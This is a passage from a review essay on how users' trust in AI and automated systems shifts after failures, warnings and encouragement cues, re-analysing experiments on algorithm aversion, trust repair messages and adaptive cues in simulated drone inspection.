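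This assumes that the user keeps using the system. Suppose they stop whenever trust falls below 0.6, because that is how much they trust themselves. One failure takes trust to 0.525, where it stays because they stop and see no more successes. Encouragement helps more in this case, since a boost of 0.1 takes trust to 0.625 and the user tries the system again. But the next failure will make them stop again unless trust has first climbed above 0.86. That would take ten successes in a row, which has only a 35% chance of happening, so the designer would probably have to repeat the encouragement several times.

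The stopping point in this version depends on the user's self-confidence, which may be the real obstacle. In one of the 2015 experiments, some participants earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target. They tended to choose the model less often than participants with stricter targets. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model (2.84 against 2.73 on a five-point scale), but those with the easy target had more confidence in themselves (3.20 against 2.67), so praising the system would do little to change their choice.

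Showing people their own mistakes may not help much either. In the first 2015 experiment, people who had seen both their own errors and the model's rated their confidence in themselves at 2.66, almost the same as the 2.70 of people who had seen neither. Their confidence in the model was 2.63, compared with 3.04 for those who had seen neither. Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model err had its effect by lowering confidence in the model, with no sign that it worked through confidence in the human. Self-confidence therefore doesn't explain why people abandon an algorithm after watching it fail, though it may explain why many never choose one.

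### How trust changes in experiments

Real users' trust fits the model only partly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether the answer was right. In the control group, the scores were a fair guide throughout. Another group received five wrong answers with high confidence scores, starting with the 11th question, and fair scores after those five.

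Up to the 40th question, the group given misleading answers bet 5.4 cents on average and the control group bet 6.6. After the 40th question, they bet 5.3 and 6.8, so the first group's bets had not recovered even after at least 25 fair questions. By then the first group judged answers almost as well as the control group (90% correct against 92%) but still bet less on its judgement.

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, the illustrative model predicts that five failures in a row cut trust to about a sixth of its starting level, and that trust then recovers almost completely within 25 questions. Participants' bets fell by only about a fifth and stayed down. A smaller $b$ would correct the size of the fall. The lack of recovery is harder for the model to fit, because the control group's bets rose quickly in the early questions, which suggests that people respond to successes. Perhaps the misleading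 answers made participants give less weight to later successes, in which case $a$ isn't constant.

The number of failures mattered less than the model predicts. One misleading answer lowered bets by about 0.5 cents, which could be chance ($p$ = .24). Five lowered them by 1.4 cents, but nine lowered them by only 0.9. When the misleading answers were all about maths or all about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and also fell by 0.53 cents on the other.

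The control group saw wrong answers about 30% of the time, yet its bets rose. Those answers came with low confidence scores, so participants had some warning. This suggests that people can tolerate frequent errors if the system signals them, and that accurate confidence scores may protect trust better than reassurance after a failure. The bets are an imperfect measure of trust, though, because someone who was sure an answer was wrong would also bet a lot.

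A mistake lowers trust more when its possible consequences are worse. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI made at most one mistake, which was always a false alarm. Participants acted either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children, then rated their trust on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 2.72 when a severe mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did.

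In the military version, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media version, the drop was 0.55 points, which could be due to chance. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some participants who saw a mistake on the first image said they changed their minds as correct answers followed, but those who saw it on the last image had no later answers that could change theirs.

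Giving failures extra weight isn't always a bias. If a false alarm could get someone killed, a user should need more than one success to make up for it. In the illustrative model, making $b$ three times as large as $a$ miscalibrates trust if $T$ means only the chance of success, but it could be reasonable if $T$ also reflects what the user stands to lose.

### Why disuse slows recovery

Participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment learned whether each answer was right regardless of their decision about it, but many real users see a system's results only when they use it. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied this situation in a simulated hospital. In each of 60 trials, participants chose between letting a robot deliver medicine by itself, which succeeded 75% of the time, and steering it by remote control. After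 a failure, the robot gave an explanation, apologized and made a promise, or denied fault. The researchers used 16 participants' choices to estimate how people moved between high and low trust.

A successful delivery had a 0.21 probability of moving a low-trust participant to high trust. A failure had a probability between 0.12 and 0.33 of moving a high-trust participant to low trust, depending on the message. Failures therefore weighed between 0.6 and 1.6 times as much as successes, much less than the threefold weight in the illustrative model. However, the robot always gave a message, which may have softened the effect of the failures.

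Participants with low trust recovered slowly mainly because they often didn't use the robot. They sent it to deliver by itself only about half the time, and steering it themselves never restored their trust. The estimates imply that if the robot gave a detailed explanation after every failure, a low-trust participant who always sent it out alone would return to high trust after five or six deliveries on average. At the rate they actually sent it, recovery would take about eleven deliveries.

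This makes a trial period look more promising than a reassuring message, because using the robot gives people the evidence they lack. A trial would help only if the robot was worth using. Participants gained 50 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 when they steered it. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned 12.5 points on average, so steering it was always the better choice. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it alone to earn as much as steering it. Participants who distrusted the robot were therefore right not to send it alone, and any message that restored their trust would have lowered their average score.

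### Apologies, explanations and promises

Trust repair is action after a failure to restore lost trust. Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates separate two things that a repair message can do, which are to keep a trusting user from losing trust and to win back a user who has already lost it:

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
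| Long explanation, with a remedy | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial of fault | 88% | 0% |

The long explanations told participants, for instance, that a smudge on the cameras had caused the mistake and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. They were the most effective at regaining trust, but even they did so only one time in ten, about half as often as a single successful delivery. Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, probably because it made people blame something else. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault.

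Preventing a loss of trust may matter more than restoring trust afterward. If participants had always sent the robot, they would have spent an estimated 79% of the time in high trust with short explanations and 74% with long ones, although only the long ones ever restored lost trust. The difference is small, and with 16 participants, a larger experiment could easily reverse it.

An apology did better in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, where Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot in tasks modelled on a construction site. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in the brick-delivery task and 38% in the brick-counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings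 of its competence recovered only partly. An apology may therefore make people like working with a robot again without convincing them that it will do the task well.

The effect varied with age. Younger participants' trust changed more but for a shorter time, participants in their mid-twenties showed the most lasting repair, and older ones changed least. Splitting 30 people by age leaves small groups. All of these measurements were taken during work sessions in a laboratory, so they can't show whether an apology still helps a week later. The robot apologised after every failure, so it is unclear how much trust would have returned without an apology.

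Trust may be hardest to repair where distrust does the most harm. In earlier research that Freel and colleagues cite, attempts to repair trust, including explanations, became largely ineffective when a social robot's error had serious consequences.

### People who prefer algorithms

The main objection to this view is that people often prefer algorithms in the first place. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm appreciation*) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Participants did so even though they knew nothing about how the algorithm worked and gave too little weight to advice of any kind.

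The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. In the 2015 experiments, most people who had no information about the model's performance chose it, and aversion appeared after people had seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues took this to mean that people are not always averse to algorithms. Logg and colleagues also used a different measure. They recorded how far people moved towards a piece of advice, while the 2015 experiments made people choose one forecaster for all the predictions that counted. Someone could take an algorithm's advice seriously and still refuse to let it do the whole task.

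An additional experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues supports both sides. They told 2,014 people that either an algorithm or another person had made a set of predictions that were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants couldn't adjust the predictions, 46% of those offered the algorithm's chose to use them, compared with 21% of those offered the other person's. People clearly preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate stranger, but most preferred their own predictions to either. Letting them adjust the predictions by up to five percentiles raised the figures to 69% and 41%, about the same gain for both. Much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be reluctance to let anyone else decide.

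Logg and colleagues' results may not extend to professionals. In a survey that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions, though some of the others may not have had a suitable algorithm.

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) attribute the aversion to several mechanisms, including a desire for agency. They also distinguish softer forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better. These differences matter for encouragement. An honest track record might persuade a user who has no evidence, but a user who wants to stay in charge could accept that the system is more accurate and still refuse to use it.

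## The view that over-trust is the harder of the two to change

The case against warnings depends on users acting on them. If most people read a warning and then accept the same advice as before, there is little danger of overshoot, and designers should worry that their warnings do too little.

There are good reasons to expect over-trust to be harder to change. A language model's wrong answers are often as fluent and confident as its right ones, so a user who has just read that the model makes mistakes may still find nothing suspicious in a wrong answer. People also tend to give an algorithm's advice a lot of weight before they have seen it fail. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on using chatbots to search for information, cites research by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice against clear evidence, even when this harmed them or others.

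*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* notes, for example, that courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. A public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. That count doesn't show how many of the people responsible had read a warning, or how many others checked their citations and caught the mistake.

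Some researchers add that over-trust does more harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that a user who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose, whereas being cautious is usually safe. This is less convincing in settings such as breast screening, where ignoring the system could mean missing a disease. Even if over-trust does more harm, it could still be easier to correct than under-trust.

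### An instruction to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether telling people to be sceptical helps them when an AI's advice gets worse. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated, while others sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. The researchers ran each task once in a laboratory and once online, making four small experiments.

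Each participant judged 216 images with advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72. Before starting, all participants read that the AI was very good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that human intuition was a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

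The extra instruction made almost no difference to what people did:

| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Final answer matched right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice from a different first-session answer | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Switched to right advice from a different first-session answer | 74.4% | 74.0% |

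The last two rows are the closest to over-reliance and its opposite, although people sometimes change their minds between sessions without any advice.

Peters and Scharlau also ran a signal detection analysis. Their $d'$ measures how well participants told the two kinds of image apart, whereas the $d$ used earlier measures how well they told right advice from wrong. With advice, $d'$ improved by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group. When the advice was right, the sceptical group gained less from it (1.4 against 1.5), and the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero. When the advice was wrong, the sceptical group lost slightly less (0.64 against 0.68), but this difference could be due to chance. Peters and Scharlau concluded that the instruction reduced over-reliance slightly at most and increased under-reliance.

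That is a very small overshoot. However, the acceptance rates barely differ, and only one of the four experiments showed any benefit from the instruction, so the safest reading is that it had almost no effect on how people used the advice. Peters draws the same conclusion in a notice from TRR 318, the research programme behind the study.

Participants did notice when the advice got worse. Their trust ratings hardly changed when accuracy fell to 75%, but dropped after the blocks at 60% and 45% and did not recover when the advice improved. Their use of the advice did recover, with $d'$ at about 2.0 in both groups before and after the bad blocks.

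The experiment made it hard for the instruction to show an effect. Both groups knew that the AI made errors, so the experiment compared a mild warning with a stronger one. The instruction also came only once, before a long task. Its effect may have faded, but that can't be the whole explanation because the groups did equally well on the first 72 images.

There was also little over-trust to correct. The published counts imply that participants were right on about 66% of the images without advice and 79% with it, while the AI was right on 80%. They would have done as well by following the AI every time. Over the three bad blocks, though, the AI's accuracy averaged 60%, which was worse than their own. A general call for scepticism did not help them recognize when those blocks had begun.

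### Warnings in a simulated diagnosis

Over-trust was much clearer in a task that people could do better without the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. Participants judged 60 samples with recommendations from a simulated AI, then 25 more without it. The AI was always wrong about one mixture of colours, which made up 10 of the first 60 samples, and right about the other 50.

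In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third saw no figure. In the second, the warning was more general: AI systems are not infallible and can make biased or mistaken recommendations. The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout. These are the error rates on the mixture that the AI got wrong:

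| Experiment and group | People | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, no AI at any point | 78 | 4% | 6% |

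Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that designers should emphasize an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted samples. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either other group. The gap between the two framings was 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment does suggest that giving people an error rate is better than telling them nothing about accuracy.

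The general warning cut the error rate by roughly 12 percentage points in the second experiment ($p$ = .005) and by 3 points in the third, which was not significant. The margin of error around the 3 points runs from a reduction of 15 to an increase of 9, so the two results are compatible. Combining both experiments, weighted by group size, gives error rates of 24% with the warning and 32% without it. People who had no AI made errors on 4% of these samples. On this rough estimate, the warning removed less than a third of the errors that the AI added.

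The best support for the view that warnings do too little comes from the third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. People who had read the warning still made eight times as many errors on the affected samples as people with no AI. Participants could check every recommendation by looking at the sample, and they were about 97% accurate without help, while the AI was about 83% accurate, so they would have done best to ignore it completely.

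The warning may have had a delayed benefit. Once the AI was off, unwarned participants in the third experiment still made significantly more errors than those who had never had it, whereas warned participants did not. An earlier experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute's 2023 paper, also found that people kept repeating a biased AI's errors after it was gone. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly after the AI was off, so it is uncertain whether the warning stopped people from repeating its errors.

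Vicente and Matute also recorded errors on the correctly advised samples, which would show whether the warning made people reject good advice. They found almost none in any group. The only correctly advised mixture that caused much trouble was the mirror image of the one the AI got wrong. In the second experiment, the error rate on it was about 6% with or without the warning. In the third, it was 5% with the warning, 3% without it and 13% for people with no AI, so warned participants kept most of the benefit of the good advice.

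These figures can't rule out overshoot in a harder task. Overshoot causes errors only when people need the advice they reject, and someone who ignored the AI here would still have given the right answer nearly every time. That answer would also have matched the good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people who saw a warning about bias were less likely to trust a fair model.

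### Paying people to be careful

Perhaps warned users keep following bad advice because they have little reason to take care. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested one incentive to take care, payment for accuracy, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They did not test warnings.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline any question. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used was almost always wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%.

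The other three experiments also varied payment. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table shows the share of questions that people declined:

| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | With AI, unpaid | With AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
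| Third | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Fourth | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Fifth | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Payment therefore restored little of the willingness to say "I don't know". It did raise the share of right answers when people had AI, from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. Paid participants also consulted the AI a little less often when they had the choice. But judging by the published rates, paid participants in the third experiment lost about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and 8 cents without it, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

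Without payment, participants with AI answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it, so some must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without in the one experiment that measured it, and payment did not significantly change confidence among people with AI.

That confidence may explain why payment had so little effect. Someone who thinks the AI is probably right has no reason to decline, and a bonus for accuracy gives them no evidence that it is wrong. Payment could help only people who already had doubts. A warning can create doubt, but it does not give anyone a motive to act on it. The experiments do not show whether a warning, alone or with payment, would have done better.

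The participants' trust was mistaken, but it may have been reasonable. Chatbots are often right about films, and the researchers also checked three more advanced models, which frequently answered all but the hardest question correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when AI advice is usually right. If they do, giving an answer instead would often be sensible.

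### Awareness and behaviour

Warnings may have weak effects because they change what people know about AI more than what they do with its advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which reviews research on systems such as company chatbots and medical assistants, separates three steps: realizing that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. A warning can succeed at the first step and fail at either of the others, since a user who suspects an answer may not have time to check it, or may check it and miss the error.

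The review finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it covers. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't see it. When Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source of information, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false AI-written claims influenced them about as much as before.

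Only the second of these studies shows a gap between awareness and behaviour. A trial that measures only how often people take advice can't show whether they became more sceptical first. The review acknowledges that this problem is common, since nearly all the studies measure reliance and few measure scepticism directly.

Vicente and Matute did ask participants what they had noticed, and the answers don't fit the explanation well, because awareness and behaviour either both changed or both stayed about the same. In the second experiment, 93% of warned participants and 82% of unwarned ones said they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations, a significant difference, and behaviour changed too. In the third, the shares were 85% and 81%, and behaviour hardly changed.

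Those answers suggest a different problem, since many users already seem to know the AI makes mistakes. In the third experiment, unwarned participants who had noticed errors estimated the error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the group that saw no figure made the most accurate estimate of the error rate but also followed the most bad advice. A warning that an AI is fallible adds little for such people, who need to know which recommendations to doubt.

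The more promising cues in the review provide some of that information or make it easier to get. Cabrera and colleagues found that describing where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, probably because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

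### Notices that users stop seeing

Regular users may stop noticing a permanent disclaimer through habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and the notice prompts a user to check every answer, 19 checks in 20 will find nothing wrong. The user soon learns that the notice doesn't predict errors, and so has little reason to keep reading it.

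Direct evidence for this view is poor. *The Transparency Trap* collected 378 responses from 52 people, who read short passages on finance, medicine and AI with a disclaimer in one of three formats or none. They rated on a five-point scale how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For the AI passages, a banner at the top scored 3.11, which the paper treats as evidence that people had learned to ignore banners. But passages with no disclaimer scored 3.12, so people were reporting the influence of something they hadn't seen. The format made no significant difference overall, and the study did not test repeated exposure over time.

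Vicente and Matute's experiments show no clear sign that a single warning wears off within a session. In the first, people who had read that 20% of recommendations were wrong stayed about equally cautious throughout, while those given no figure followed more bad advice as the task went on. In the second, the benefit of the general warning did not change significantly over the session. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so they can't show what happens after months of use.

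Peters and Scharlau suggest that continuous display may work better than a single message. They cite an earlier experiment with learners in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. This result is compatible with habituation, since a permanent notice could work well on the first day and hardly at all by the third month. People who stop reading the notice may not return to their earlier level of reliance, because they may remember what it said. To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow users for weeks and compare a permanent notice with one that appears only when an answer is doubtful.

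### When a warning does too little and when it overshoots

The weak effect of warnings doesn't by itself show that over-trust is harder to change than under-trust. None of the experiments in this section included an encouragement cue, which might have had an equally weak effect. *The Decision to Verify* notes that researchers have paid less attention to under-reliance, so failures to reduce over-trust may just be better documented.

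Weak warnings are also consistent with the evidence of overshoot, since a warning's strength could account for both findings. In the model where users accept advice that clears a bar, suppose a user with $d = 1$ accepts 60% of wrong advice and 89% of right advice. A weak warning that raises the bar by 0.1 lowers these rates to 56% and 88%, while a strong one that raises it by 1 lowers them to 23% and 60%. If the AI is right in 70% of disagreements, the user loses about 0.2 right answers per 100 disagreements with the weak warning, which few experiments could detect, and more than 9 with the strong one. Researchers would therefore report that warnings do nothing if they tested the weak one, and overshoot if they tested the strong one.

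The ease of checking affects which advice people reject. Vicente and Matute's participants could compare each recommendation with the cells in front of them, and the warning led them to reject little or no good advice. People estimating the number of beans in a jar had no such check, and the interventions reduced their reliance on good advice as well as bad. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human over-reliance to language models that use software tools, cites a similar finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI is easy compared with doing the task alone. But easy checking doesn't guarantee that people will check. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, checking took only a glance, and warned participants still accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations.

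Whether people answer before they see the advice may matter most. Bo and colleagues' participants answered first, as did those who judged photographs of cities, and in both cases some of the interventions reduced useful reliance. Peters and Scharlau's participants saw the advice together with the image, and Vicente and Matute's saw it together with the tissue sample. In those studies, the warnings had little or inconsistent effect. Someone who already has an answer can heed a warning without extra effort by keeping that answer, while someone who doesn't has to do the task from scratch and may find it easier to accept the advice.

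The experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, participants and warning wording. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first also reduces over-reliance by itself, so a warning could have less to correct. A direct test would be to give the same warning to people who answer before seeing the advice and to people who answer afterwards. If the explanation is right, the first group would reject more advice of both kinds, while the second group's behaviour would mostly stay the same.

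## Experiments that tried to move trust in both directions

None of the experiments described so far gave warnings and encouragement to similar people doing the same task. If a warning fails in one study and encouragement fails in another, we can't tell whether trust is harder to lower or to raise, because the tasks, wording and stakes also differ. A fair comparison needs both in one experiment, which can also test the third view, that the kind of cue matters more than its direction.

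The kind of cue might matter if, as in the model, users accept advice that is convincing enough to clear a bar. A cue without reasons can only move that bar. Suppose a distrustful user accepts 31% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. Encouragement without reasons that lowers the bar by 1 raises acceptance to 69% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, so much of the new reliance is on wrong advice. Reasons that made only the right advice more convincing could also raise its acceptance to 69%, while leaving acceptance of wrong advice at 16%.

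Likewise, reasons that made only the wrong advice less convincing could reduce over-reliance without the loss of reliance on correct advice that a general warning causes. Good reasons should therefore work in both directions, while cues given without reasons should have a drawback in both. Real explanations don't separate right from wrong advice so cleanly, because an argument for a wrong answer can also be convincing.

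### How the drone program detected over-trust and under-trust

In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, a simulated drone flew along a road with marked checkpoints. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone look for potholes or inspected a photograph themselves. The program flagged relying on the drone as a sign of over-trust if people were more accurate than the drone in the current weather.

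The program showed a cue only if it had flagged the current choice and at least one of the previous two. In a storm, someone who chose automatic, manual and then automatic inspection would see a cue after the third choice, but someone who chose automatic twice and then manual would not, because they had just corrected themselves. A later version also flagged manual inspection when the drone was more accurate, and applied the same rule to those flags.

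The experimenters controlled the drone's accuracy, so they could assume that the drone was better in good weather and people were better in bad weather. This is right on average, but people vary. In a test with 32 other people, manual accuracy in good weather averaged 83%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 88% for the drone. Some people probably did better than the drone, and a cue to stop inspecting manually would have been bad advice for them.

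### A warning when the drone gets worse

In the first experiment, the drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. A thunderstorm then lowered its accuracy to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed all participants the drone's reliability throughout, including this drop. One group got no cue, and four groups each got a different bare cue whenever the rule detected over-trust: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with an unhappy face, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

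| Cue | People | Manual checks, good weather | Manual checks, bad weather | Correct results, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Unhappy drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Only the group with the written message did significantly more manual checks in bad weather than the group without a cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the word "choice" helped by connecting the warning to something participants could do. The falling tone may have been hard to hear over the simulated thunder.

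The written message also helped participants tell roads with potholes from roads without them. Their sensitivity ($d'$) in bad weather was 0.92, compared with 0.38 for people with no cue. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, although the rise from 60% to 72% is about what we would expect from the increase in manual checks. Manual checks in the storm were about 86% correct and automatic ones 50%, so increasing the share of manual checks from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from 58% to 73%. Participants would have reached about 86% by checking everything themselves, so the best cue corrected only part of the over-trust.

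These results come from the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. Another 78 steered the drone away from the route and ran out of time. The published figures don't give the groups' starting sizes, but if they were equal, each group had about 39 people, so the message group lost about a quarter of its members and the triangle group more than half. Unequal losses could have distorted the comparison between cues, especially since manual checks took longer and made it harder to finish.

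The message gave no reason, but it appeared only when participants were making the worse choice, so unlike a permanent disclaimer it signaled when to be careful. Participants had few other ways to find out, because they never learned whether an inspection had been correct. The message might matter less to people who can see how well a system is performing.

### One message for both mistakes

*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) tested the written message against both over-trust and under-trust. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight. The weather went from good to bad and back to good for some participants, and from bad to good and back to bad for the others. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. About half of the participants in each sequence got cues when the rule detected over-trust or under-trust.

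The table shows how often people inspected manually:

| Weather and group | People | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good: no cue | 17 | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good: cue | 18 | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad: no cue | 21 | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad: cue | 14 | 45% | 22% | 71% |

Okamura concluded that the cue worked in both directions. Groups that got the cue changed their manual checking significantly every time the weather changed, while groups without it did so only when the storm returned in the third block. But Okamura tested each group separately, and finding a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two changes differed.

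A better measure is how much more the cue group changed than the group without a cue. Okamura did not test these differences, but we can work them out by subtracting the averages:

| Change in weather | Better response | Change without cue | Change with cue | Extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good to bad, after first block | Rely less on drone | +5 points | +31 points | 26 points |
| Bad to good, after first block | Rely more on drone | −14 points | −23 points | 9 points |
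| Bad to good, after second block | Rely more on drone | −2 points | −28 points | 26 points |
| Good to bad, after second block | Rely less on drone | +31 points | +49 points | 18 points |

The changes after the second block are hard to interpret because the groups already differed. When good weather returned, for example, the cue group was inspecting manually 50% of the time and the other group 28%. The cue group ended only 4 points below the other, so 22 points of the apparent 26-point effect came from closing the gap that the earlier warnings had created.

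The changes after the first block are easier to compare because the groups began at almost the same level. The cue appeared to lower reliance by 26 points and raise it by only 9. This 17-point difference could easily be chance, so it gives little support to the view that encouragement is weak. The published test statistics imply standard errors of about 12 and 13 points for the two effects, which give a standard error of about 18 for the difference.

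There was also less under-trust than over-trust to correct, and the cue seems to have reduced both by about the same proportion. When the weather first improved, people without the cue still inspected manually 32% of the time, compared with 22% for people with it. That difference of 10 points is 31% of the mistaken choices made without the cue. When the weather first got worse, people without the cue mistakenly relied on the drone 72% of the time, compared with 50% for people with it, a difference of 22 points, or again 31%.

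Correcting over-trust was more valuable than correcting under-trust. In the separate test of manual inspection, people were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in bad weather, so choosing the worse option lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points in good weather and 29 in bad weather. At those rates, the cue would have improved overall accuracy by about half a point when it corrected under-trust and about 6 points when it corrected over-trust.

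The cue did not always work, either. For people who began in bad weather, the program showed it at about half of the third, fourth and fifth checkpoints. Yet over the whole first block they inspected manually 45% of the time, compared with 46% for people without the cue. By the third block, people without the cue had also increased their manual inspections, to 63%. Okamura suggests that 16 checkpoints had taught them how the drone behaved, so a cue may partly work by speeding up learning that would happen anyway.

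Both kinds of mistake triggered the same message. After a manual choice, it warned people against relying on themselves. It was meant to raise reliance on the drone, so it counts as an encouragement cue, but it did not praise the drone. Unlike praise, a message that questions people's choice might make them compare themselves with the system.

The drone was also an easy case for restoring trust. Participants had read that its reliability could change with the weather, so they could blame its poor performance on the storm and see that the storm had passed. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had no such reason to think that the statistical model would stop making errors. The drone experiment therefore doesn't show that a short message would restore trust among people who think a system is simply unreliable.

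### A task where people intervened too much

In another experiment, Okamura had 32 people fly a simulated drone along a 10-kilometre course. The autopilot flew by default, and participants could take over at any moment with the arrow keys. Every 0.12 seconds, the program recorded whether the participant or the autopilot was steering. It counted participants as relying on the autopilot if the autopilot had steered for more than half of the last 12 seconds.

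The drone's autopilot had a success rate of 93% in good weather, 69% in the storm that followed, and 91% when good weather returned. Twenty other people who flew by hand scored between 79% and 81% throughout. The cue was again a bare message, reworded as "Choosing AUTO / MANUAL might not be appropriate."

| | Good weather | Storm | Good weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual flying, no cue (17 people) | 67% | 69% | 57% |
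| Manual flying, cue (15 people) | 51% | 74% | 48% |
| How often the cue appeared | 38% | 10% | 30% |

Under-trust was the more common mistake here. People without the cue took over most of the time in good weather, even though the indicator showed the autopilot was very reliable. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants said they took over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. They seem to have paid more attention to what the drone was doing than to its reliability figure.

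The cue appears to have reduced under-trust more than over-trust. In the first stretch of good weather, people with the cue flew manually 16 points less than people without it. In the storm, they flew manually only 5 points more, but people were already flying by hand most of the time, so the cue had little over-trust to correct. The two groups may have differed from the start, since there was no stretch without cues in which to compare them. The 16-point difference also has a standard error of about 8, and Okamura did not test it. Still, the result fits poorly with the claim that distrust is always the harder problem.

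Bad reliance on the autopilot can worsen performance, measured here as average distance from the centre of the course. The autopilot alone strayed by 2.72 metres and people flying alone by 3.06. People who had the autopilot but no cue strayed by 3.51 metres, worse than either alone. People who had both the autopilot and the cue strayed by 2.39 metres, better than either alone. The difference between the two groups that had the autopilot narrowly missed significance ($p$ = .06).

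### Explanations for and against an AI's answer

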